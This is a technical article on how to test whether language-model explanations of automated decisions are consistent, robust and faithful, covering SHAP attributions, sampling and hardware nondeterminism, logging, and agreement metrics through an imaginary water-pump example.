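# Testing whether language-model explanations of automated decisions are consistent and reliable

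## What is explained, what explains it, and what "reliable" can mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to the people who have to act on them. Its established methods produce numbers and charts, such as a bar chart showing how much each input raised or lowered a score. Not everyone can read those charts, so developers have begun to use large language models to write the explanations. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) survey this practice in *LLMs for Explainable AI*. In one of their examples, a language model describes the patterns and thresholds that triggered an alert from an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for attacks.

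A language model's written explanation of an automated decision is easier to read than a chart but harder to check. The wording may change each time the model generates it. The explanation may misreport the numbers it is based on, or report them correctly when the numbers themselves misdescribe the system. Asking whether the explanation is "reliable" doesn't distinguish between these faults, and a test that catches one can miss the others.

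### Two arrangements

In the first arrangement, a *decision model* (such as a classifier, control agent or optimiser) makes a prediction or decision. A separate method computes *attributions*, numbers that each measure how much one input raised or lowered the decision model's output. A separate language model, the *explainer*, then puts the attributions into words to produce a *narrated explanation*.

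Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using electricity data from a household near Paris. XGBoost, a program that fits large sets of decision trees, predicted each week's consumption from nine inputs: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. SHAP, the attribution method described below, divided each prediction among those inputs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each received the prediction, the inputs, the decision model's error statistics and the attributions sorted by size, and each wrote at most six bullet points.

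Tools differ in what they pass to the explainer. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) sends ChatGPT a plot and a limited list of values. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), written for energy systems, instead of plots passes a structured record containing the prediction, the top inputs in order, the direction of each one's influence and some reliability scores. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which explains image classifiers, uses no language model. A fixed rule inserts phrases such as "a large complex structure" into a template, so the text cannot vary between runs or include an invented cause. The text is incomplete, though, because the template mentions only what supported the prediction. Anyone who needs only a ranked list in sentence form may not need a language model.

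In the second arrangement, a language model reads the case, decides, and gives its own reasons, called a *self-explanation*. There are no attributions linking the decision to the text, so the tester has no intermediate record to compare the text with. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a self-explanation is unlikely to be introspection, because the model generates its reasons by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how that process ran. Asking for reasons may also change the decision. The remaining test is to change the input and observe what the model does.

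### Attributions and SHAP values

SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, split the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For a case x with M inputs,

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is the average prediction (the base value) and each other φ is the attribution of one input. This is the additive property: base value plus attributions equals the prediction, with nothing left over.

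SHAP calculates attributions by starting from the average prediction, which is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the case. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. When inputs interact, the order matters. If revealing either of two inputs alone adds 0.10 to the prediction but revealing both adds 0.40, the first input revealed gets 0.10 and the second gets 0.30. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each input receives 0.20.

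The numbers depend on choices that few readers see, although they always add up to the right total and so look exact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress two of these choices: the reference against which the method compares the case, and what it means for an input to be "absent". One version of SHAP fills in absent inputs with values from reference data. Another takes the average prediction among cases that share the known inputs. The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which is rare in machinery.

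The difference matters, for example, when a model uses vibration but ignores motor temperature, in a plant where hot motors also tend to shake. Under the second version, learning that the motor is hot raises the expected prediction, so motor temperature gets a positive attribution even though changing that input would not change the model's output. Neither version gives the effect of physically cooling the motor. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

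### An imaginary pump

Take an imaginary water utility whose decision model gives pump 7 a failure risk of 0.82, against an average of 0.20. The SHAP values for this imaginary case are:

| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Vibration | +0.31 |
| Motor temperature | +0.22 |
| Hours since service | +0.14 |
| Inlet pressure | −0.08 |
| Air temperature | +0.03 |
| Sum | +0.62 |

The sum equals the difference between 0.82 and 0.20. A sound narrated explanation might read: "Pump 7 is at high risk mainly because of its vibration reading. Motor temperature and hours since service also raise the risk; inlet pressure lowers it slightly." The four inputs that this explanation names as reasons are its *cited factors*.

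### How a language model samples its words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Each token's probability is usually proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose the explainer for the imaginary pump has written "The main reason is" and, at temperature 1, the next word is "vibration" with probability 0.60 and "heat" with probability 0.40. The split becomes 0.69 to 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and 0.55 to 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the program skips the draw and takes the most likely token. Because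 the model continues from the text it has already written, a single draw can change the rest of the explanation. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, describe how tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which token ranks first when the top scores are nearly equal.

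A tester may not be able to set the temperature at all. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), states that setting the temperature has no effect and triggers no error, so a test log may record "temperature 0" even though that setting never applied.

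### Qualities that come apart

*Consistency* is how closely explanations of the same decision agree across repeated runs on the same input. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists this agreement among its metrics for explanations and notes that only non-deterministic methods need it. Explainers that sample their text are non-deterministic, so the metric applies to them.

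A test of agreement must specify what has to match. *LLM4Trust* (2026) runs each task five times and counts a sample as inconsistent unless all five outputs are identical. This strict standard suits short labels, but it counts harmless rewording in a paragraph as inconsistency. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the claims in each text, because runs that agree on the answer can still give contradictory explanations.

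Imagine that the pump tool, over ten runs, returns this text every time, to the letter:

> Pump 7 is at high risk mainly because of its inlet pressure.

That is perfectly consistent and false. Inlet pressure lowered the risk. Now imagine two runs of a different tool:

> Vibration contributes most to pump 7's high risk, and motor temperature comes second.

> The second-largest contributor to the high risk is motor temperature. The largest is pump 7's vibration.

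The second tool's wording varies, but its content stays the same and matches the attributions. It still fails the identical-output standard, which the first tool passes. Consistency still matters, because a maintenance planner who reads one main reason on Monday and another on Tuesday, for the same data, cannot tell which to act on. Measured consistency also depends on the model's temperature setting. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of how language models label text, deliberately avoided temperature 0, on the grounds that agreement there is trivial and is little evidence of how strongly the input supports the answer. It makes sense to test a deployed tool at the setting its users will get.

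*Robustness* is how far an explanation stays the same when an irrelevant detail of the input changes. Relabeling pump 7 as pump 12, or listing the five inputs in another order, should still leave vibration first in the explanation. The explanation may need to change when the vibration reading changes a lot, since one that stayed the same for every input would be useless.

*Attribution accuracy* is whether a narrated explanation correctly reports the order, direction and values of its attributions. The inlet-pressure sentence gets the order and direction wrong. *How good is my story?* (2024) scores rank, sign and value separately, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adapts this scheme. The earlier paper scores only the values that appear in the text, whereas the later one counts a missing value as correct, so vague prose can score highly.

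An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it names are the ones that made a difference to the decision. Accurate narration does not guarantee this. For the model that ignored motor temperature, an explainer could copy the attributions accurately and still name an input that had no effect on the decision. An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is wrong. If a loose sensor produced pump 7's vibration reading, "mainly because of its vibration reading" would be a faithful account of a mistaken prediction.

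*Plausibility* is how reasonable an explanation looks to its reader, regardless of whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and later work, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), still uses the distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Ratings support this at least in part. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three annotators rated 80 explanations on a three-point scale. Explanations from the original models averaged 2.92, and those from models trained to bring their reasons closer to what drove their answers averaged 2.88. Both averages are too close to the top of the scale to distinguish the two groups.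 Herrewijnen and colleagues note that plausibility also varies with the reader, because technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson but alert a specialist to an error.

Jacovi and Goldberg also ask testers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports this view. Language models predicted another model's behaviour with and without that model's self-explanations, and the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore carry information about how a model decides, but they leave most prediction errors uncorrected.

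An explanation is *useful* if the reader does better with it than without it. For someone supervising automated decisions, this largely means *appropriate reliance*, which is accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works.

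Well-written explanations can also fail to be useful. In the household electricity study, Lukassen and colleagues tampered with past consumption figures to make the predictions unreliable, then had explainers narrate the resulting attributions. Judges flagged 30% of these cases as unreliable when they saw the inputs, attributions and error statistics, and 15% when they also saw the narrated explanation. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, rather than people, so the figures do not apply to operators in a control room, but they show how fluent narration of bad inputs could hide the problem.

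The literature uses these words loosely, so a tester should check how each score was measured before comparing scores. *LIFT* (2025), on truck driving risk, uses "robustness" to mean consistency, or agreement on identical inputs. Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" is a mathematical condition: if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's attribution must not fall. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, "self-consistency" means a match between what drove the decision and what drove the explanation. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes tests that treat stability under changed inputs as a sign of faithfulness, although the inlet-pressure sentence could stay the same through any number of irrelevant changes without being faithful.

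### The order of testing

Repetition is a sensible first test because it needs only the tool and one saved input. Repeated runs show whether the main reason in the explanation changes with random sampling. The next test is to make small changes to the input. Changing a pump's label shows whether the explanation is sensitive to details that should not matter, and changing its vibration reading shows whether it responds to those that should. If a tool fails these tests, later results are harder to interpret, because a verdict on one run's explanation may not hold for the next.

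For narrated explanations, the tester can then compare the text with its attributions, which catches wrong rankings, reversed directions and invented figures. The inlet-pressure sentence would fail this check. Self-explanations have no attributions to compare, so the tester goes straight to changing the cited factors and running the decision again. Narrated explanations need this test as well, since it catches reasons that match the attributions but made no difference to the decision. Two measures summarise the results. The *necessity score* is how often changing one factor changes the decision, and the *sufficiency score* is how often the decision stays the same when the tester keeps one factor and removes the other changeable ones.

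Trials with readers come last because they cost the most. They identify explanations that pass every earlier check but still persuade a planner to accept a risk score based on readings from a loose sensor.

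## Why the same decision gets different explanations

Running a tool twice on the same saved input is an easy test, but the two explanations can differ for several reasons. The attributions given to the explainer may have changed. The explainer may have sampled different words from the same probabilities or received a slightly different prompt. The vendor may also have replaced the model without changing its name. To find the cause, the tester has to hold all but one of these factors constant.

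### Attributions that change between runs

An exact SHAP calculation needs the decision model's average output for every combination of known and absent inputs. The imaginary pump's five inputs have 32 combinations, and sixteen inputs have 65,536. For each combination, the program fills in the absent inputs from rows of reference data, called the background, and averages the predictions. Kernel SHAP, a program that works with any decision model, saves time by using a sample of background rows and, when there are many inputs, a sample of combinations. A new sample produces different attributions even though the model, the case and the prediction have not changed.

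In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the random choice of background rows affects explanations on four datasets: German Credit (988 records), Diabetes (392), ACS Income (45,960) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000). They trained five kinds of decision model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They then explained each test case five times, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per case. Each run used 100 background rows, a sample size common in the official SHAP tutorials. Between runs they changed only the seed, the number that starts the random generator used to pick the rows.

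They compared the pairs in three ways. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions. The top-3 Jaccard distance looks only at which inputs have the three largest attributions, ignoring sign:

distance = 1 − (inputs in both top threes) / (inputs in either top three)

It is 0 when the two sets match, 0.5 when one member differs and 1 when they share nothing. Rank-biased overlap compares the full rankings and gives more weight to the top ranks. As a baseline, Hwang and colleagues simulated disagreement by splitting a fixed total at random among the inputs (for ℓ2) and by randomly perturbing a shared ranking (for the other two measures). They counted the pairs whose disagreement exceeded the low end of each simulated range.

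By ℓ2 distance, the share of pairs above the baseline rounded to 0% in every case. The top three inputs looked much less stable. With FT-Transformer and randomly drawn background rows, 24% of pairs exceeded the baseline on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Because this baseline lies below the smallest possible change, these percentages count every pair whose top threes differed by at least one input. The leading input differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes, so 42.9% can't be treated as a typical rate for SHAP.

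Small numerical changes can reorder a ranking when attributions are close together. Suppose a rerun for the imaginary pump gives vibration +0.26 and motor temperature +0.27, instead of +0.31 and +0.22. Each value has moved by 0.05, the ℓ2 distance is about 0.07 and the total is still +0.62, but motor temperature now ranks first. An explainer that describes both tables accurately will give a different main reason for each. Rankings can also vary when the model's prediction is confident. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, yet no input reached the top three in more than three of the five runs.

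Larger samples reduce disagreement between explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, where the program could use all 313 training rows and every combination of inputs, the share rounded to zero.

Exact methods avoid sampling combinations. TreeSHAP calculates exact SHAP values for tree-based models such as XGBoost by working through the structure of the trees. One version takes its averages from counts stored in the trees during training, so it needs no background sample and gives the same values each time for a given model, apart from rounding. Another version uses background rows, so its values are exact only for those rows and can change if the tool draws new rows for each explanation. TreeSHAP does not work on neural networks. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose programs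 even for their tree models, so their rates don't describe TreeSHAP.

The tester can rule out this source by computing the attributions once, saving the table and passing it to every explainer run. To study the source instead, the tester recomputes the table with several seeds and leaves the explainer out. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for one run over 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases, or roughly ten seconds a case, so five reruns for a single alarm would take under a minute on similar equipment.

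### Sampling by the explainer

Even when the attribution table is fixed, explanations may differ because the model samples words at random. With the earlier hypothetical probabilities of 0.60 for "vibration" and 0.40 for "heat", two independent runs give the same main reason only 52% of the time (0.60² + 0.40²). A modest reduction in temperature does little when two words are nearly tied. Halving it to 0.5 raises the agreement rate to 57%.

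A tester who runs the explainer on the utility's own server can set temperature to 0, or keep the normal temperature and fix the seed so that every run makes the same draws. Some hosted models reject or ignore the temperature setting; according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores it. Software between the tester and the model can also lose the setting. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's toolkit that treated an explicit 0 as "not set", so requests ran at a default near 1.0.

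Where no control works, the tester can only let sampling vary and repeat the request enough times to see the spread.

### Differences at temperature 0

Rounding causes the tiny numerical differences that can change the text even at temperature 0. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

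A language model adds up long lists of numbers to score each token, and a GPU splits those sums into pieces. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the split depends on how many requests the server groups into a batch. The same request therefore gets slightly different rounding on a busy server than on a quiet one, which is enough to flip a near-tie between two tokens. The paper also reports that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time, which is evidence against the common theory that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in a random order.

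Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true. After the researchers replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. In a separate speed test, the fixed-order version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

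Prefix caching, like batching, can change a model's output. This common feature stores intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) varied only prefix caching, sending requests one at a time at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. It used 80 tasks, each needing about ten successive requests in which a model called software tools. With caching off, repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens. Turning it on changed the output in between 36.2% and 91.2% of tasks, depending on the model and server software. Storing the model's weights in fewer bits made the problem worse, raising the rate for one Qwen model on one server program from 37.4% at 16 bits to 82.5% at four. The rate should be lower for a single short explanation, which has fewer chances to diverge than a ten-step task. But explanation tools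 are still at risk because they typically open every prompt with the same long instructions.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of GPUs can also change a model's responses. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. According to the summary of those results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), these models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens.

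On its own server, a utility can turn off prefix caching, use only one type of GPU and send test requests one at a time. It should check that the settings took effect. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, one server program's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cache in place. Server software also offers fixes that allow batching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode built on the fixed-order calculations. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, checks it against a fixed-order calculation and rolls it back when the two disagree. Customers of a hosted service usually can't make any of these changes.

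These effects also occur in tools that run above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities in the imaginary choice between "vibration" and "heat" fall in that range. In a tool with ordinary sampling, though, the random draw will probably cause far more variation than the rounding.

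### The prompt

How a prompt asks for reasons affects how repeatable those reasons look. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) compared 13 prompt formats in two tasks: matching a client with a financial adviser, and rating how risky a user's prompt is. Each format asked the model to explain its own decision by naming the three factors that most influenced it. The formats differed in tone, in layout and in whether they told the model that its answer was being evaluated. Twelve let the model name factors in its own words, while the other required it to choose from a fixed list of 18 client fields in the first task and eight risk categories in the second.

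Pawar and colleagues compared the prompt that used a fixed list of names with an otherwise matching prompt that allowed free wording. They measured *positional instability*, the fraction of the three positions whose text changes when the same input is run again. The fixed names cut the average from 0.929 to 0.235 in the adviser task and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the risk task.

Much of that drop may come from how the measure treats paraphrase. If one run for the imaginary pump lists "vibration reading, motor temperature, hours since service" and the next lists "high vibration, motor heat, hours since service", positional instability is 0.67, although the reasons are the same. A fixed list prevents this, but real changes still count, and a swap of the first two factors would also score 0.67. The remaining 0.235 means that, on average, about 0.7 of the three positions changed per repeat. Some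 of this could be ordinary sampling. Pawar and colleagues set temperature to 0 for all the models in their main study, but OpenRouter lists that setting as unsupported for one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.

A fixed list of factors is worth adopting for a tool like the pump explainer, if only because it lets a program match each cited factor to an input. However, the explainer then cannot cite anything that is not on the list.

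Prompts can also change without anyone editing them. The template for one Llama model inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, the change of date made outputs differ for up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a hardware fault. They solved the problem by using the same date in every prompt. A tester should therefore save and reuse the complete prompt that the model receives, rather than the template. Deliberate changes of wording belong in a separate robustness test.

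### New versions and retrained models

The same model name may refer to different models at different times. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol", and an alias like this can later point to a different model. Dated names are safer, but the versions they refer to are eventually shut down. OpenAI lists 1 April 2027 as the shutdown date for a version of GPT-5.4 nano dated March 2026. Before a version is shut down, the tester can run it and its replacement on the same saved cases.

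A replacement model may well cite other reasons. When Pawar and colleagues gave the same inputs to different models, the factors the models cited overlapped by an average of 0.676 in the adviser task and 0.729 in the risk task, where 1 is complete overlap. A new version can also remove controls that kept the old one consistent. Some tools make a model fill in a predefined form by forcing it to call a piece of software. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that the new models reject forced calls, which their predecessors accepted, and recommends an instruction plus a strict format instead. If the pump tool used a forced call to enforce its list of factor names, the utility would have to rebuild and retest that part.

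Retraining the decision model is a different case, because the new model may actually use different evidence. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 text classifiers on each dataset, changing only the random seed. They kept models with equivalent accuracy and texts that all of them labelled the same way, then computed attributions with a method that involves no random sampling, so any disagreement came from training. Their stability score is the average correlation between one model's attributions and the mean of the others'. It was close to 1 when every sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the task was to tell them apart. When the second class was defined only by the absence of "John", and so had no telltale word to point to, that class's score fell to about 0.7. The same might be true of a "no fault"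 verdict on a pump, which also rests on the absence of warning signs, but this would need to be checked.

Hwang and colleagues compared how much attributions changed when they retrained the model and when they redrew the background rows. Retraining generally changed them more on the two small datasets, and redrawing changed them more on the two large ones. A utility with only a few hundred recorded pump failures therefore has particular reason to check the effect of retraining. The decision model stays frozen in other tests, but for this one the tester trains several copies with different seeds and explains the same cases with each, keeping the attribution settings fixed. If equally accurate copies disagree about the main reason for pump 7's risk, that reason depends partly on the random seed used in training.

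### What to log

The following records let a tester rerun an explanation, or at least find out what changed.

| Part | What to save |
|---|---|
| Decision | The input after any preprocessing, the prediction, and an identifier for the exact trained model |
| Attributions | The values, the method and software version, the background rows, the seed and the number of input combinations |
| Request | The complete prompt with any inserted date, the permitted factor names, every setting sent, and any warning or error |
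| Explainer | The model name in the response as well as the name requested, and the reasoning setting |
| Own server | Software version, weight format, GPU type and number, batch and cache settings, and the order of requests since the last restart |
| Output | The full text the reader saw, and when |

The order of requests belongs in the log because earlier requests determine what is in the cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that when the researchers restored the cache to a known state, each way of processing the request repeated exactly. Hosted services reveal much less. OpenAI (2023) described a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each response that changes when the company updates the model or its servers. Where a vendor supplies such a code, it belongs in the log too. The code can show that the system changed, but it can't restore the earlier version, so the saved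 text may be the only reliable record of what a maintenance planner read from a hosted explainer.

### Repeatable output and true output

A developer can make most tools look consistent by fixing the seeds, setting the temperature to 0 and storing the attribution table. This is useful for tracing a bug or replaying an incident, but it selects one possible explanation without checking that it is right. At temperature 0, the imaginary explainer would give "vibration" every time, and nobody would see that "heat" had a probability of 0.40. With a fixed seed, the German Credit applicant would get the same three main factors on every run, although other seeds give other factors.

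A method can become more repeatable while moving away from the result it is supposed to approximate. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with 100 representative points chosen by K-Means, which groups similar cases. The attributions then barely changed between runs. But for decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three attributions differed from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. They point out that this is not simply an error, because the condensed background defines a slightly different quantity. A planner reading the explanation could not tell that the quantity had changed.

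## Measuring how far explanations agree, and when they should change

The tester measures how far a tool's explanations agree by making the same request for an explanation many times, using the settings its users get.

### Repeating one case

A random sample of recent decisions shows how the tool behaves in ordinary use. The tester can add harder cases, such as predictions close to an alarm threshold or cases whose largest attributions are nearly equal. The hard cases need a separate score, because pooling them with the random sample would make the tool look worse than it usually is.

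For each case, the tester saves the complete request and sends it N times, using a new session each time so that the model's context contains no earlier answer. The tester also counts runs that time out, end in a refusal or stop mid-sentence, because replacing them with retries would make the tool look more reliable than it is for the planners who use it.

Decisions and explanations need separate scores because one can vary much more than the other. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. On a text-similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, answers to factual questions averaged 0.921, and answers that required a justification averaged 0.551. A single score for both would have hidden this gap, though part of it is probably due to wording, since there are more ways to phrase a justification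 than a publication reference.

In a narrated tool like the imaginary pump explainer, the decision model runs once and its risk figure of 0.82 goes into every request. The decision therefore does not vary, and if the risk figure changes between runs, the tester has failed to hold the input constant. A language model that explains its own decision may decide differently on different runs. The tester should then compare explanations only among runs that reached the same decision, since the reasons for inspecting a pump should differ from the reasons for leaving it alone.

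### Scoring the decisions

The simplest score is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, known as the *majority vote*. *LUMOS* (2026) calls this share decisional consistency and calculates it from eleven answers to each multiple-choice question. The score doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. With four options, at least three of the eleven answers must match, so the score can't fall below 0.27.

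*Decision entropy* also reflects how the minority splits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. Unanimity gives 0 bits and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. Suppose the imaginary utility lets a language model decide what to do about pump 7, and 27 of 30 runs return "inspect now" while three return "wait". The entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits. If those three runs had returned three different answers, the majority share would still be 0.90, but the entropy would be 0.63 bits.

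A majority vote over repeated runs can be right on every case even when single runs are often wrong. In the example, the majority answer is an inspection, but a planner who asks once has a one-in-ten chance of reading "wait". Unless the deployed tool uses a majority vote, single-run accuracy is closer to what the planner gets.

### Scoring the cited factors

Suppose the imaginary explainer describes pump 7's attribution table ten times. All ten texts cite vibration first and motor temperature second, and they differ only in the third factor.

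| Runs | Third cited factor | Effect according to the text | SHAP value | Average overlap with the other nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Hours since service | Raises risk | +0.14 | 0.89 |
| 1 | Air temperature | Raises risk | +0.03 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Inlet pressure | Raises risk | −0.08 | 0.50 |

The overlap here is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of factors cited in both texts divided by the number cited in either (one minus the Jaccard distance used earlier for attributions). Two runs that cite the same three factors score 1. Any other pair shares two of the four factors cited between them, vibration and motor temperature, so it scores 0.5. Of the 45 pairs among the ten runs, 28 match and 17 do not, so the mean is (28 × 1 + 17 × 0.5) / 45 = 0.81.

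The baseline for that figure is 0.46, the average an explainer would score by picking three of the five inputs at random. The useful part of the scale for this tool therefore runs from 0.46 to 1.

The table's last column follows the method in *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), averaging each response's similarity to all the others and then averaging those results. The overall figure is the same 0.81, but the intermediate scores identify the two odd runs. Both runs score 0.50, so the scores don't show which one matters more. Citing air temperature is a small lapse, because it did raise the risk, though by less than service hours. Citing inlet pressure as a cause is false and might send a fitter to the wrong part.

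Recording the direction along with each factor would not separate them. "Inlet pressure raises the risk" would then count as a different item from "inlet pressure lowers the risk", but none of the other nine texts mentions inlet pressure, so the overlap would stay at 0.50. The tester therefore also needs a *count of contradictions*, which can include pairs of runs that make incompatible claims and runs that make a claim incompatible with the evidence in the request. In the pump example, the count is zero between runs and one against the attributions, so comparing runs only with each other would have missed the one serious error in the set.

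Jaccard similarity ignores the order in which texts rank factors. Suppose one text ranks vibration first, motor temperature second and service hours third, and another swaps the first two. Their Jaccard similarity is 1, although a planner might start work in a different place depending on which text they read. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement, is the share of factor pairs that the two texts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here two pairs agree and one does not, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Unlike rank-biased overlap, described earlier, tau requires both lists to contain the same factors. Neither measure works for a text that gives no ranking, such as "several readings contributed".

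A maintenance planner may learn more from a simple tally than from any of these averages. Vibration and motor temperature appeared in all ten runs, service hours in eight, and air temperature and inlet pressure in one each.

### A perfect score in a clinical system

In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) describe a system that predicts which heart-failure patients in intensive care will die in hospital. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model writes an explanation from SHAP values, clinical notes and reference knowledge. They generated the explanation 30 times with the SHAP values, patient data and retrieved evidence fixed, and recorded 1 for each factor a text mentioned and 0 for each it omitted. They then compared each pair of texts by cosine similarity, which here is the number of factors both texts mention divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each mentions.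 The average over all pairs, rescaled as (1 + cosine)/2, was 1.000.

The formula gives higher scores than Jaccard similarity. In the pump example, a mismatched pair has a cosine of 2/3, compared with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. The mean over the 45 pairs is therefore 0.87 instead of 0.81, and rescaling raises it to 0.94. Because lists of 0s and 1s never have a negative cosine, two explanations with no factor in common would still score 0.5 after rescaling.

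Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the score reached a ceiling because the set of mentioned factors hardly changed. Their design made this likely, since ordinary code wrote passages listing the main factors with their values and effects, and the language model received those passages in its prompt. This is good engineering, but it means the test measured little more than whether the model kept mentioning the factors it had been given.

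A mention of a factor also counts as 1 regardless of what the text says about it. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a smaller model, some of its explanations stated that a patient was receiving dobutamine, a heart drug, when the patient was not. Under this measure, "receiving dobutamine" and "not receiving dobutamine" are a perfect match. A stricter score, which required a factor's name, value and direction all to be right, averaged 0.718 over the main model's 30 texts. This score reflects variation in the attributions as well as in the writing, because the researchers compared each text with a newly resampled set of attributions.

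### Comparing whole texts

Extracting the factors cited in explanations is laborious when they can be worded in any way. A common shortcut is to compare whole texts using *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and similar texts tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and one minus the cosine serves as a distance.

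Wu and colleagues tested how well such scores match human judgement. They generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts and had 2,976 people rate pairs of responses for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. Scores from an embedding model had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings, and BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences, had one of 0.74. The correlations were as high as 0.91 for questions about short stories but ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for prompts from real chat logs. A request to explain an alarm is probably more like the chat-log prompts, since the answer is longer and less constrained.

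Reversed claims are especially hard for these scores because one word may be the only difference. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a tool meant to flag any rewrite that changed an instruction's meaning. It flagged a rewrite when cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96, so the tool raised no flag. The tool approved every rewrite, including all 56 that changed the meaning and all 15 that were faithful. Its rankings were worst for changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

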